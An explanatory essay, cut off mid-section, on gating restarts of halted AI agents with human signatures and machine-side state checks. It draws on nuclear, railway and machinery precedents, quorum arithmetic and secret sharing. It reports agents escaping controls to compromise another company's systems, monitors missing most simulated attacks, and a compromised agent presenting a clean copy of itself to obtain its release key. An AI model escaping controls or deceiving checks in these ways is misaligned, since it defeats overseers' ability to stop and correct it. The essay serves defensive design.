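# Two-Key Human Authorisation for Restarting Halted AI Systems, and the Limits of Human Override

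## What a two-key restart is and where the idea comes from

A two-key restart is a rule that lets a halted AI system run again only when one or more accountable people have approved the restart and a machine-side check has shown that the system is in a known state. The idea comes from the control of nuclear weapons, where "two keys" has had two different meanings. For AI, it is still mostly a proposal.

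Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by operating other software, to prepare its supplier payments overnight. At two in the morning a monitor, a separate program that reads the agent's activity, detects the agent requesting a password to a system unrelated to payments and cuts off all of the agent's access. The on-call engineer reads the log and finds the request odd but probably harmless. The payments must go out at eight, and the finance director is already asking when the agent will be running again.

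The first half of this story is close to current practice. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. The hours between two and eight have had much less attention. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

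### The terms

At two o'clock the monitor imposed a *halt*, a stop after which the system may not act until someone or something releases it. A pause is a halt meant to be short. After a halt, the engineer can clear the alarm, which is called a *reset*. In safe designs, a reset permits the agent to start but does not start it. The *restart* happens when the agent acts again. The *restart gate* is the set of checks and approvals that must all succeed between the halt and the restart.

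A *steward* is a named person with the authority and the duty to approve or refuse a restart. In the example, this might be the head of payment operations, and probably should not be the finance director, who needs the restart to be approved. The steward's approval is the *human key*, and it must be in a form the gate can verify. It is usually a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret number can produce and which others can check. The *system key* is a machine-side credential that becomes available only after the halted system passes checks, for instance that its program, settings and stored notes match an approved version.

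An *override* is a human decision that replaces the machine's, whether to stop a system or to start one. An engineer who stops an agent that the monitor has passed as healthy is overriding the monitor, and so is a director who orders a start after the state check has failed. A strict two-key gate allows the first and forbids the second, so people can stop the system on their own judgment but can't start it unless the state check has also passed.

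The steward's position also differs from that of someone watching a dashboard. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it happens, while a person *on the loop* watches the system act and may intervene. If the person falls asleep, the action waits in the first case and the system carries on in the second. Usage varies, and Perez cites a broader legal definition that counts anyone able to intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, which would cover both positions.

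*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for business software, illustrates the first position. The agent may initiate a sensitive operation, such as restarting a safety-critical industrial process, but the software suspends the operation and asks a person to approve it. The operation continues if the person approves and ends if they refuse. If no one answers, it ends or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's rule. A two-key restart would normally combine the two positions. People are on the loop while the agent runs, since they don't want to approve every small step of a payment run, and a steward moves into the loop to decide whether to restart the agent after a halt.

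### Why starting takes more than stopping

Safety rules tend to make stopping as easy as possible. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop take priority over every other function. Railways also gave many people the means to stop a train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, received detonators (small charges that clip to the rail and go off under a passing wheel). A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. AI agents can also be stopped without human action. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes circuit breakers that halt an agent when it passes a limit, such as a spending limit.

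Either of two watchers can stop an agent (a logical OR), but two checks must both pass before it restarts (a logical AND). Suppose, for illustration, that each watcher misses a real danger one time in ten and raises a false alarm on one quiet night in twenty, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can stop the agent, only one danger in a hundred gets past both, but they stop it needlessly on nearly one quiet night in ten. If both had to agree to stop it, needless stops would fall to one quiet night in 400, but nearly one danger in five would get through. For restarts, the same arithmetic favours requiring both checks. If each check independently passes one faulty system in ten and refuses one sound system in twenty, requiring both lets through only one faulty system in a hundred but refuses nearly one sound system in ten.

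Both rules therefore make it more likely that a mistake leaves the system halted. This is worthwhile only if a needless halt does much less harm than a missed danger, and the size of that difference varies a great deal.

Perez's clearest example of a missed stop is an accident on an escalator at a Boston-area station. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of it and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A needless stop on the same escalator can also injure riders, though needless stops usually just cause delay. One British train operator counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay in total. Halting a whole industry can do far more harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, the US government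 suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 jobs lost on the Gulf Coast.

One disputed case in AI began on June 12, 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The last restrictions ended on July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the bypass that prompted the order. Whether the nineteen days of restrictions were justified depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and Anthropic maintained that it was narrow and already known.

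So the case for making restarts harder to authorise than halts cannot rest on halts doing little harm. A better argument is that a halt can give people time for checks. Before the halt, every minute of discussion may make the danger worse. If the halt contains the danger, people can then make checks that would have taken too long before. Also, unless the monitor constantly raises false alarms, a system that has just tripped it is more likely to be faulty than the same system on an ordinary night, so the fact that it worked yesterday is a weaker reason than usual for running it.

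Aviation applies different standards of evidence to grounding an aircraft and returning it to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, within days of the type's second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after a directive set out the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again. The return depended on proof that the operator had removed the risk. The grounding order set no return date, and the return did not have to wait for the accident investigation to finish.

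The argument assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true. A chemical plant's running processes keep heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. American rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Even the grounding order let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing. A halted payments agent may already have sent half its instructions, and the banks will carry those out even though the agent has stopped. The rule that anyone may stop a system is sound when the system has a safe state to stop in, but for other systems someone has to design that state first.

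### Two people from one organisation

The older meaning of "two keys" is the two-person rule, which the US Air Force uses to prevent one person from launching a nuclear weapon by accident or malice. When a launch order reaches a control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. They keep the envelope in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also holds a launch key. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, and the officers must turn their keys at the same moment. A crew in another control centre then has to verify the order and turn its own keys before any missile launches.

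Besides the locks and distances, Air Force policy requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does it wrongly. Without that knowledge, the second officer could help with the task but couldn't check the first officer's work.

Both launch officers serve the same air force, and their procedure tests whether an order is genuine but has no step for asking whether it is a good one. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The president's own decision needs no second key. Two engineers from the payments team who both sign at seven in the morning would give their company about the same protection. The rule would stop a careless or malicious person from restarting the agent alone, but it wouldn't stop two engineers who both want to be finished by eight.

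Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, applies the two-person rule to AI agents. For a high-risk action, which could include a restart, two or more different people must each sign their approval of exactly that action, and whoever initiated it cannot be one of them. Neither a manipulated agent nor a single coerced approver can therefore act alone. The missile crews did not face the first of these dangers, that the system under control may itself be compromised. Schrock notes that a full set of signatures is evidence of approval but does not show that the signers understood what they approved.

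### Two authorities, each with a veto

Dual-key control addressed a different worry, that one ally might use a weapon without the other's consent. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed sixty Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, and American officers kept custody of the warheads. The British government faced criticism at home for having so little say in American nuclear operations on its soil. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts that the government asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The two sides settled on a key for each government.

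The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. The orders also travelled by separate routes, one from the US Strategic Air Command and one from the Air Ministry in London. A Minuteman officer who refuses to turn a key on a genuine order is disobeying it, but an American officer at a Thor site would have been doing his job if he withheld his key because Washington had sent no order.

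The dual-key arrangement had weaknesses. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then began correcting the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled devising ways around the dual keys as "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intent. Twigge and Scott think it possible that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis, because the Americans never fitted the coded locks they used elsewhere. They find it almost inconceivable that the one American at each launch could have overridden the British.

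The demand for readiness weakened the safeguard more gradually. Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles. Preparing a launch would then have taken 24 hours with warheads from the main bases, or 57 with warheads from a central store, compared with fifteen minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. American custody now consisted only of holding one key. Secretary of State Christian Herter had been warned that an ally who held the other key could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds. A restart gate that holds up a company's eight o'clock payments will face the same kind of pressure to give up safeguards for speed, even if both keys remain.

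A two-key restart for AI borrows from both the Minuteman and Thor systems. When several stewards must sign, their relationship is much like that of the Minuteman officers. Pairing a human key with a system key is closer to Thor, because the two keys serve different purposes. The human key covers whether the system should run and who will answer for it, while the system key covers whether the machine is in the state everyone believes it to be in.

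The likeness to Thor is loose, though, because Britain and America had separate interests and chains of command. A system key has no interests, and in many companies the people who build and run the state check would probably report to the steward who signs. If the steward can have the check adjusted until it passes, the steward controls both keys, like the RAF officer whose weight was on the American keyway.

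### Where the idea stands for AI

Proposals for two-key restart of AI systems appear in self-published protocols and draft standards. Pearson's *Deterministic Human Governance for Autonomous Systems* comes closest to the full design, requiring human authority, a certified machine state and valid timing for a restart. KILLSWITCH.md, a self-published specification for stopping AI agents, belongs to a family of files whose most severe level requires only the human key, in the form of human intervention before any restart.

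*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes freezing an agent's session until a named person decides or a time limit expires. Operators can configure what happens when the limit expires, and one permitted setting returns the session to normal operation. An operator could therefore comply with the protocol and still let a halted agent resume without human authorisation.

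Sato's and Schrock's texts are Internet-Drafts, working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Individuals may submit such drafts on their own behalf, as Sato and Schrock did. Both drafts expire in March 2027 unless updated. As of early December 2026, no standards body appears to have adopted a two-key restart for AI. Binding rules are scarce even for stopping AI systems, which is the easier half of the problem. Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement about stopping.

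## The halted machine and the system key

When the monitor cut off the payments agent's access at two in the morning, it may not have stopped everything the agent had started. No single switch stops every part of an agent. The agent repeatedly calls a language model, which often runs on another company's servers, and uses the model's answers to run tools, the programs that send files and change records. It holds credentials (passwords and access tokens for other systems). It may also have queued jobs or started sub-agents, which are further agents that do parts of the work. If the engineer stops only the model calls, a payment file already in the upload queue will still go to the bank at eight.

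### What has to stop and what has to survive

It is probably best to remove credentials first, because without them even a forgotten sub-agent can do little outside its own process. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs when an operator halts one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The operator still has to choose the right scope, because halting one session may leave sub-agents running in others, while halting the account stops work unrelated to the alarm.

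No scope covers systems that belong to someone else. Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blocking the agents' credentials at OpenAI would not have ended any access they had already gained at Hugging Face.

Machine designers know a version of this problem. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the international standard on preventing unexpected start-up, covers the power supply, stored energy such as a compressed spring, and outside influences such as wind. A queued job is much like the spring because it can act after someone has cut the power, and a message from another company's agent is a bit like the wind. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires stop controls on linked machines to also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.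 It also requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns. For an agent, this would mean staying halted after its server reboots.

Cutting everything at once can itself do damage, for instance by leaving a batch of payments half sent. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists several standard categories for stopping a motor. In category 0, the control removes the motor's power immediately. In category 1, it slows the motor down and then removes the power, and in category 2 it slows the motor down and holds it still with the power on. The equivalents for an agent would be to revoke every credential immediately, to finish or reverse the current transfer and then revoke them, or to keep the agent's process and memory alive but let nothing out. Investigators would usually prefer the last, because it lets them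 examine the agent's working memory. But it depends entirely on whatever is containing the agent, and the EU regulation requires continuous monitoring of the stop for machines stopped with the power on.

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes software that makes the gentler kind of stop easier. The software is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and lets an operator pause, resume or stop each agent separately. It also keeps a buffer of actions that it can roll back, which by default can use up to half the computer's memory. A rollback can restore a file the agent has changed, but it can't reverse a bank transfer.

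The people deciding whether to restart the agent need to know what state it was in when the monitor halted it. That includes its recent inputs, stored notes, queue, software versions and settings, as well as the alarm. The agent also needs to start from a known, clean state, but the quickest way to do that is to delete everything and load an approved copy, which destroys the evidence. So someone has to copy the halted state before anyone deletes it.

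An intruder who got into the agent would want to edit the log, so the log needs protection too. In Metere's software, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. The EU regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any change to their software, legitimate or not. Records of safety-software versions must remain available for five years, and a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

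A request for a decision may also go unanswered. Under Sato's protocol, the software contacts a list of designated people in order. If it reaches the end of the list without a decision, the session ends in suspension or termination. However, an operator can let a session return to normal if it has only run out of time. The safer rule is to always keep the agent halted when nobody answers. A company can accept that rule only if it has another way to send urgent payments, such as a clerk with a bank login.

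A complete restart would then pass through the following states.

| State | What the agent can do | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Act within its normal permissions | Any monitor or authorised person halts it |
| Halted | Nothing outside its own process | Someone saves the evidence, deals with the alarm and resets it |
| Reset | Still nothing, but the gate now accepts a request to restart | The state check passes and the stewards sign |
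| Authorised | Still nothing | Someone gives the start command before the approval expires; otherwise the agent returns to halted |
| Running with limits | Act with fewer permissions or smaller sums, under closer monitoring | A steward lifts the limits after a set period without alarms |

A new alarm returns the agent to the halted state from anywhere in the table.

### Why a reset must not start the machine

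Three of these states look the same from outside because the agent does nothing in any of them. A factory example shows why they need to be separated. Suppose a technician is working inside a robot's fenced cell after a colleague has pressed the emergency stop. If pulling the button back out restarted the robot, someone who did so while tidying the control panel could kill the technician. The EU regulation therefore requires that releasing an emergency stop only permit a restart, without triggering one. Restarting after any stoppage takes a deliberate action on a control.

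The regulation makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart without human action if that creates no hazard. Ordinary software also relies heavily on automatic restarts. When a job dies, the scheduler usually starts it again. The scheduler must therefore be able to distinguish a halted agent from a crashed one, or it will undo the halt within seconds.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, treats reset, start and the prevention of unexpected start-up as separate functions. According to the documentation for PLCnext industrial controllers, the standard requires all the protective equipment to be working before a manual reset. The operator must have an unobstructed view of the danger zone and deliberately use a separate device. The reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot reset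 the machine.

When the operator cannot see the whole danger zone, the standard suggests two reset buttons, one inside the zone and one outside, as Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* explains. The operator must press both within a limited time before the machine will accept a start command, which forces someone to go in and look.

An engineer who clears an agent's alarm from a laptop at home cannot see the danger zone. A comparable rule might make the gate reject a reset unless the engineer has opened the agent's queue, outgoing connections and list of sub-agents in the last few minutes. This would not show that the engineer had understood the records.

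### Reset and continue

British railways have decades of experience with an automatic stop that drivers can clear too easily. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal fitted with it. The driver must then contact the signaller, who controls train movements in the area and can see which tracks are in use. Some drivers have instead reset the system and driven on, which the industry calls "reset and continue".

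Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reconstructed one such case in *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey, 18 August 2006* (2007). A freight train driver passed a red signal because he mistook the green signal at the next platform for his own. The driver of a passenger train setting off from that platform on a conflicting route saw the danger and braked. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stopped the freight train 35 metres past the signal.

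The freight driver was moving again about half a minute later, without having called the signaller. He had taken out the key that lets the locomotive run and put it back in, which shut down the cab controls and cleared the brakes. His train ran through and damaged points that the signaller had set for the passenger train. The signaller had no direct radio link to the freight locomotive, so he turned the next available signal red, and the train stopped there, about a kilometre and a half beyond the signal it had first passed.

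The driver thought it was a false alarm because he had already had two at Purley and could see green signals ahead. He had also pressed the TPWS override button earlier, while reversing out of the yard. The override lasts only sixty seconds, but if it had still been active when he passed the red signal, TPWS would not have stopped the train. His employer's 1999 training video on TPWS did not mention that a driver had to contact the signaller.

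So the person whose mistake had triggered the stop also judged it to be spurious. TPWS physically stopped the train, but only the rule book required the driver to get permission before continuing. Even without the trick with the key, a driver could apply power again after a minute without speaking to anyone.

The driver's reset was the weaker half of the system. *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (Train Protection Strategy Group, 2015) records 929 occasions up to the end of 2014 on which TPWS stopped a train that had passed a red signal. Drivers wrongly reset the system and continued after 41 of them, or about one in 23. The equipment failed to work properly on only five of 1,770 occasions between 2002 and 2013. Although the two counts cover different periods, the rate of wrongful resets was about fifteen times the rate of equipment failure.

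RAIB also cites research on why drivers did this. TPWS braked trains at some speed restrictions and station buffers where drivers saw no need for it, and drivers correctly reported only about a third of its brake applications. The cab display made the problem worse because the same red light flashed for TPWS and for a separate warning system. The investigators recommended a display that identifies a stop caused by a red signal, and a change to stop drivers resetting TPWS with the locomotive key. RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*, a project by the rail industry's safety body, developed panels to help drivers work out why the brakes had come on. New trains were to have a three-light panel, but an industry working group judged it impractical to require the change on existing trains and left the decision to each operator.

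A better panel makes the driver less likely to misunderstand a stop, but it does not make the train's power depend on the signaller's consent, as a two-key gate would.

Asking for permission doesn't help if the wrong person gives it. *Operational incident following signal passed at danger, Bethnal Green, 8 April 2018* describes a driver who, after passing a red signal, misunderstood the signaller and thought he was to follow instructions from his own company's control office. The controller judged him fit to continue and authorised him to drive to the next station. But the driver's fitness was only part of the decision, and the signaller was responsible for the line. A restart gate would have had to reject the controller's approval, even if he gave it in good faith.

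### How the system key works

Pearson's protocol withholds power until a separate device has checked both the machine and the approval, which closes the gap that the Purley driver went through. *From Theatrical Safety to Mathematical Certainty* (2026), which introduces the first version, requires a signed human authorisation for any recovery. Pearson's architecture summary makes this one of three conditions and assigns the checking to a "secondary observer", a simple device physically separate from the system it monitors. Data flows only from the system to the observer, so the system cannot send the observer commands. The observer also has its own wire for halting the system.

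The summary gives only the outline of the exchange that follows a halt. With ordinary cryptographic practice filling in the details, it would go roughly like this:

1. The observer measures the halted system. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes, of the program, the settings, the stored notes and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds). It compares the results with those on record for the approved version.
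2. If they match, the observer generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. It combines the measurement *m*, the nonce *n* and an expiry time *t* into a single challenge, *c* = hash(*m*, *n*, *t*).
3. The stewards review the case and sign *c*.
4. The observer checks that the signatures come from people with authority over this system, that *t* has not passed, and that a new measurement still gives *m*.
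5. If everything is in order, it releases the agent's credentials or, in a physical machine, the power to the motors. The agent then waits for a start command.

Each part of the challenge prevents a different abuse. Without the nonce, someone could save Tuesday's approval and reuse it after Thursday's halt. Without the measurement, someone could alter the agent's notes after the stewards approved it but before it started. The expiry time prevents the company from using a 7 a.m. approval at midnight, when the facts may have changed.

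A random nonce is very unlikely to repeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers a 128-bit nonce for licensing AI chips. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

Pearson states the restart condition as a product, which one can write as

*R* = *H* × *S* × *T*

where *H* stands for human authority, *S* for certified state and *T* for valid timing. If any of them is zero, *R* is zero and the system stays halted.

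The product works as intended if each term can only be zero or one. Elsewhere, however, the protocol scores a system's alignment by how closely its behaviour matches a certified reference. If the terms were also scores, a strong one could make up for a weak one. Suppose the gate opened at 0.7 and the timing was valid. A state score of 0.75 would fail with a human-authority score of 0.9, because the product is 0.675, but would pass if another signature raised human authority to 1. The extra signature would then have made up for doubt about the machine's state, which two keys should prevent. A separate minimum for each term would solve the problem. Pearson's summary omits the thresholds, so it is unclear which version the protocol uses.

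It also omits the keys and the hardware specifications and reports no tests. Its main illustration is a hypothetical spacecraft whose ion thruster overheats too far from Earth for people to intervene in time. Pearson uses this to argue that a system should not be free to repair and restart itself. The distance would also delay the human key, so the example works only if the thruster is safe while it waits. The protocol is therefore best read as one author's clear statement of what a gate should check. There is no evidence yet on whether anyone can build it at a reasonable cost.

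Some of the parts exist in working software. Metere's program checks the signatures on add-on modules before loading them, and its 356 tests include 95 simulated attacks, such as forged signatures and tampered logs. Metere describes it as a hardening framework and leaves secure hardware and formal certification to the organisation using it.

### What a matching measurement proves

The observer's signed measurement, called an attestation, is good evidence that the halted agent has the measured weights and configuration, if the observer is sound and measured the right things. If an intruder had planted an instruction in the payments agent's notes telling it to collect passwords, the notes would no longer match the approved copy, the check would fail, and the company could restore a clean version.

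But an agent can trigger an alarm without any tampering. For example, the approved model might read an unusual invoice and conclude that it needs a password to another system. The measurement would still match, because the agent that caused the alarm is the approved one. If the invoice is still in the queue, the restarted agent may well do the same thing again. An attestation can rule out some causes of a halt, but it cannot show that the behaviour behind the halt has gone. A later section discusses the separate evidence needed for that.

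Stored notes are also harder to certify than weights. The weights stay the same until someone installs a new model, so they can be checked against one approved hash, but an agent's notes are supposed to change every day. A hash can show that the notes have changed but not whether the change is harmful. The company can return to the last approved copy and lose the work since then, or it can have someone read the changes. Many companies also can't check the model's weights themselves, because the model runs on a supplier's servers. They can check their own program and settings, but they would need the supplier to attest to the weights.

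Current evidence suggests that having an AI monitor examine the halted agent's record and certify that it looks normal would add little assurance. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, for a report on the risks of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. An alarm from such a monitor is still a good reason to halt an agent, but restarting one because the monitor found nothing would be poorly justified.

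### Who can hold the key

The halted agent must never hold the system key. The monitor halted it because it may be compromised or acting against its owners' wishes, and with the key it could sign its own release. Keeping the key secret from the agent isn't enough. If the agent can choose what the observer measures, it can present a clean copy of itself and obtain the key through the normal process.

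Metere points out a version of this mistake in OpenClaw. Users can add a plugin that logs what the other plugins do, but OpenClaw loads it like the rest, without checking its signature. Anyone who can slip in a harmful plugin can therefore also replace the one meant to catch it. Metere proposes that the host program check signatures before any plugin code runs. Similarly, the EU regulation requires makers of machines that learn to prevent both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules where the change could create a hazard.

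In Petrie's design, the chip contains only the key for checking signatures, built into its circuits. The signing key stays with whoever authorises the chip's use, so a thief who takes the chip apart would not find a key that could license it. Petrie also proposes that the signing key work only when several independent parties cooperate, as the next section explains.

Petrie also plans for the opposite danger, that someone destroys every copy of the signing key and the chips never run again. The remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places. A company that uses a restart gate needs backups for the same reason. If it loses its system key, it cannot restart a sound agent by the approved route, and its engineers will be under pressure to build a way round the gate.

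### Chips that stop without a licence

Petrie's proposal is an extreme form of the restart gate, because the chip must keep obtaining permission to run. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, and every operation lowers it. While the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working. To get more allowance, the block sends out a new nonce, and the authoriser signs a licence valid only for that nonce.

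The blocks work as a dead man's switch. The chip stops when it no longer receives licences, so nobody needs to notice a danger or send a stop signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. To defeat the blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. This estimate is for a design, and Petrie does not report a manufactured chip.

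A licence of this kind is close to a human key without a system key. It shows that the authoriser recently approved the chip's use, but it does not depend on which model the chip is running, so a chip with a valid licence would still run a compromised agent. Petrie leaves open how authorisers, who might be national regulators or the members of an international agreement, would decide whether to grant a licence.

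Licences are also a slow way to stop anything. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that chips can keep running through a network failure. If a busy chip received one day's allowance at a time and the authoriser decided at a random moment to stop renewing it, the chip would run for another twelve hours on average. That is too slow for the engineer at two in the morning, but licences could be a valuable backstop if every quicker method had failed.

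A rival design might combine the licence with a state check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares Petrie's scattered blocks with a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. A full processor could in principle measure what the chip is running, which a block of 40,000 transistors could hardly do, but it would also give an attacker one target instead of thousands.

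*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a chip whose licence has expired may continue at reduced capacity, rather than stop completely, until its operator obtains a new licence. For a restart gate, reduced capacity makes more sense after approval than as a substitute for it, because a slower chip can still run a compromised agent, and stealing a password takes very little computing.

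### A machine-side check after human approval

In all these designs the machine-side check ends once the system starts, but German road law also applies it to manoeuvres made after that. Sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act cover driverless vehicles and require a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre. If a lorry is blocking the lane and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must put itself into a safe state, propose a way to continue and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor may then approve the manoeuvre. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out, and must stay in or return to a safe state.

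The EU regulation has a similar arrangement for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse vehicles. A remote supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. The machine's control system must continue to perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, and the machine cannot run if the supervisory function is inactive.

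In both cases, as in a two-key restart, the person's approval is necessary but not sufficient. Here, though, the halted machine does the machine-side check on itself. This is reasonable when the likely danger is a person in the road and the machine's sensors are sound. It would be a poor safeguard if someone had tampered with the vehicle, because a compromised vehicle could pass its own check. An AI agent could also be allowed to reject its own restart, since the worst result would be a needless halt, but its approval could not replace the independent observer's.

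The check is also easier for a vehicle, which can compare a manoeuvre with what its sensors detect in the road. Whether a payment is dangerous often depends on facts the agent cannot observe, such as who really controls the supplier's new bank account. A built-in check could reliably block a payment above a fixed limit, but would be much less likely to catch a well-forged invoice.

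## How many people must agree to a restart

The system key can confirm that the payments agent is the approved version, but a person must still decide whether to run it. If the company names only one steward, a dead phone battery can delay payments, and a thief with that steward's laptop can restart the agent. If two stewards must approve, one stolen laptop is no longer enough, but a dead battery on either steward's phone can delay payments. A quorum, written *k*-of-*n*, eases both problems by letting any *k* of *n* stewards approve the restart.

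### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each holder is reachable in time with probability *a*, and an attacker controls each holder's key with probability *c*. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that enough of them can approve (availability) and the chance that the attacker can approve without them (compromise) are

availability = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

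compromise = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *c*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

where both sums run from *i* = *k* to *n*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*.

If each keyholder has a probability *a* = 0.9 of being available and *c* = 0.05 of being compromised, a 2-of-2 rule has a 0.9² = 81% chance that enough keyholders are available to authorise a restart and a 0.05² = 0.25% chance that enough are compromised to do so. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that enough are available rises to 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 99.1%. The same sum with 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 gives about a 0.12% chance that enough are compromised.

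| Rule | Availability | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

A 3-of-5 rule is more reliable and more secure than 2-of-2, even though there are more keys to steal. It still works when two holders are away, and an attacker needs three keys instead of two. But adding holders without raising *k*, the number of keys required, makes the gate easier to break. Under 2-of-5, for example, an attacker can target the two weakest of five holders.

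These figures assume that stewards fail independently, which probably makes larger quorums look better than they are. Five stewards who use the same model of laptop and the same login service can all lose their keys to one intruder. If there is also a 1% chance of an event that exposes every key at once, the chance of compromise rises to about 1.1% for 3-of-5 and 1.2% for 2-of-2, and most of the relative difference between them disappears. Stewards also tend to be unavailable at the same times. At two in the morning, each might be reachable with probability 0.5, and 3-of-5 would then succeed exactly half the time, no better than a single steward. Stewards can also make the same mistakes, which a later section discusses.

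### Splitting one key among several people

A gate can collect *k* separate signatures, but sometimes there is only one key to protect, such as the key that decrypts the agent's credentials. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Padlocks would work, but the scientists would need 462 of them, one for each possible group of five, because every such group must face a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

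Shamir's solution uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, and each holder gets its value at a different nonzero point.

For *k* = 2, suppose the secret is 17. The person setting up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 60, and a prime number, say 101. The line is *q*(*x*) = 17 + 60*x*, and each holder gets the remainder when a value of *q* is divided by 101. The first holder gets 77 from *q*(1) = 77, the second gets 36 from *q*(2) = 137, and the third gets 96 from *q*(3) = 197. The first two can recover the secret by extending the line back to *x* = 0. They calculate 2 × 77 − 36 = 118, which leaves a remainder of 17.

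The first holder alone knows only the number 77. The secret could be 17 with a slope of 60, 50 with a slope of 27, or any other number from 0 to 100, because exactly one slope fits each. All 101 are equally likely, so one share gives no information about the secret. Shamir proves that, for any *k*, someone with *k* − 1 shares knows no more about the secret than someone with none. Real systems use a much larger prime, so that nobody can guess the secret.

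Secret sharing is vulnerable whenever the whole secret exists in one place, which happens when the dealer splits it and each time the holders recombine it. Shamir imagines a cheque-signing device that reads three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's signature key and later destroys it. The executives have to trust the device to do so. In a restart gate, malware on such a device could copy the key during one legitimate restart and approve every later restart without the holders.

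### Signing without assembling the key

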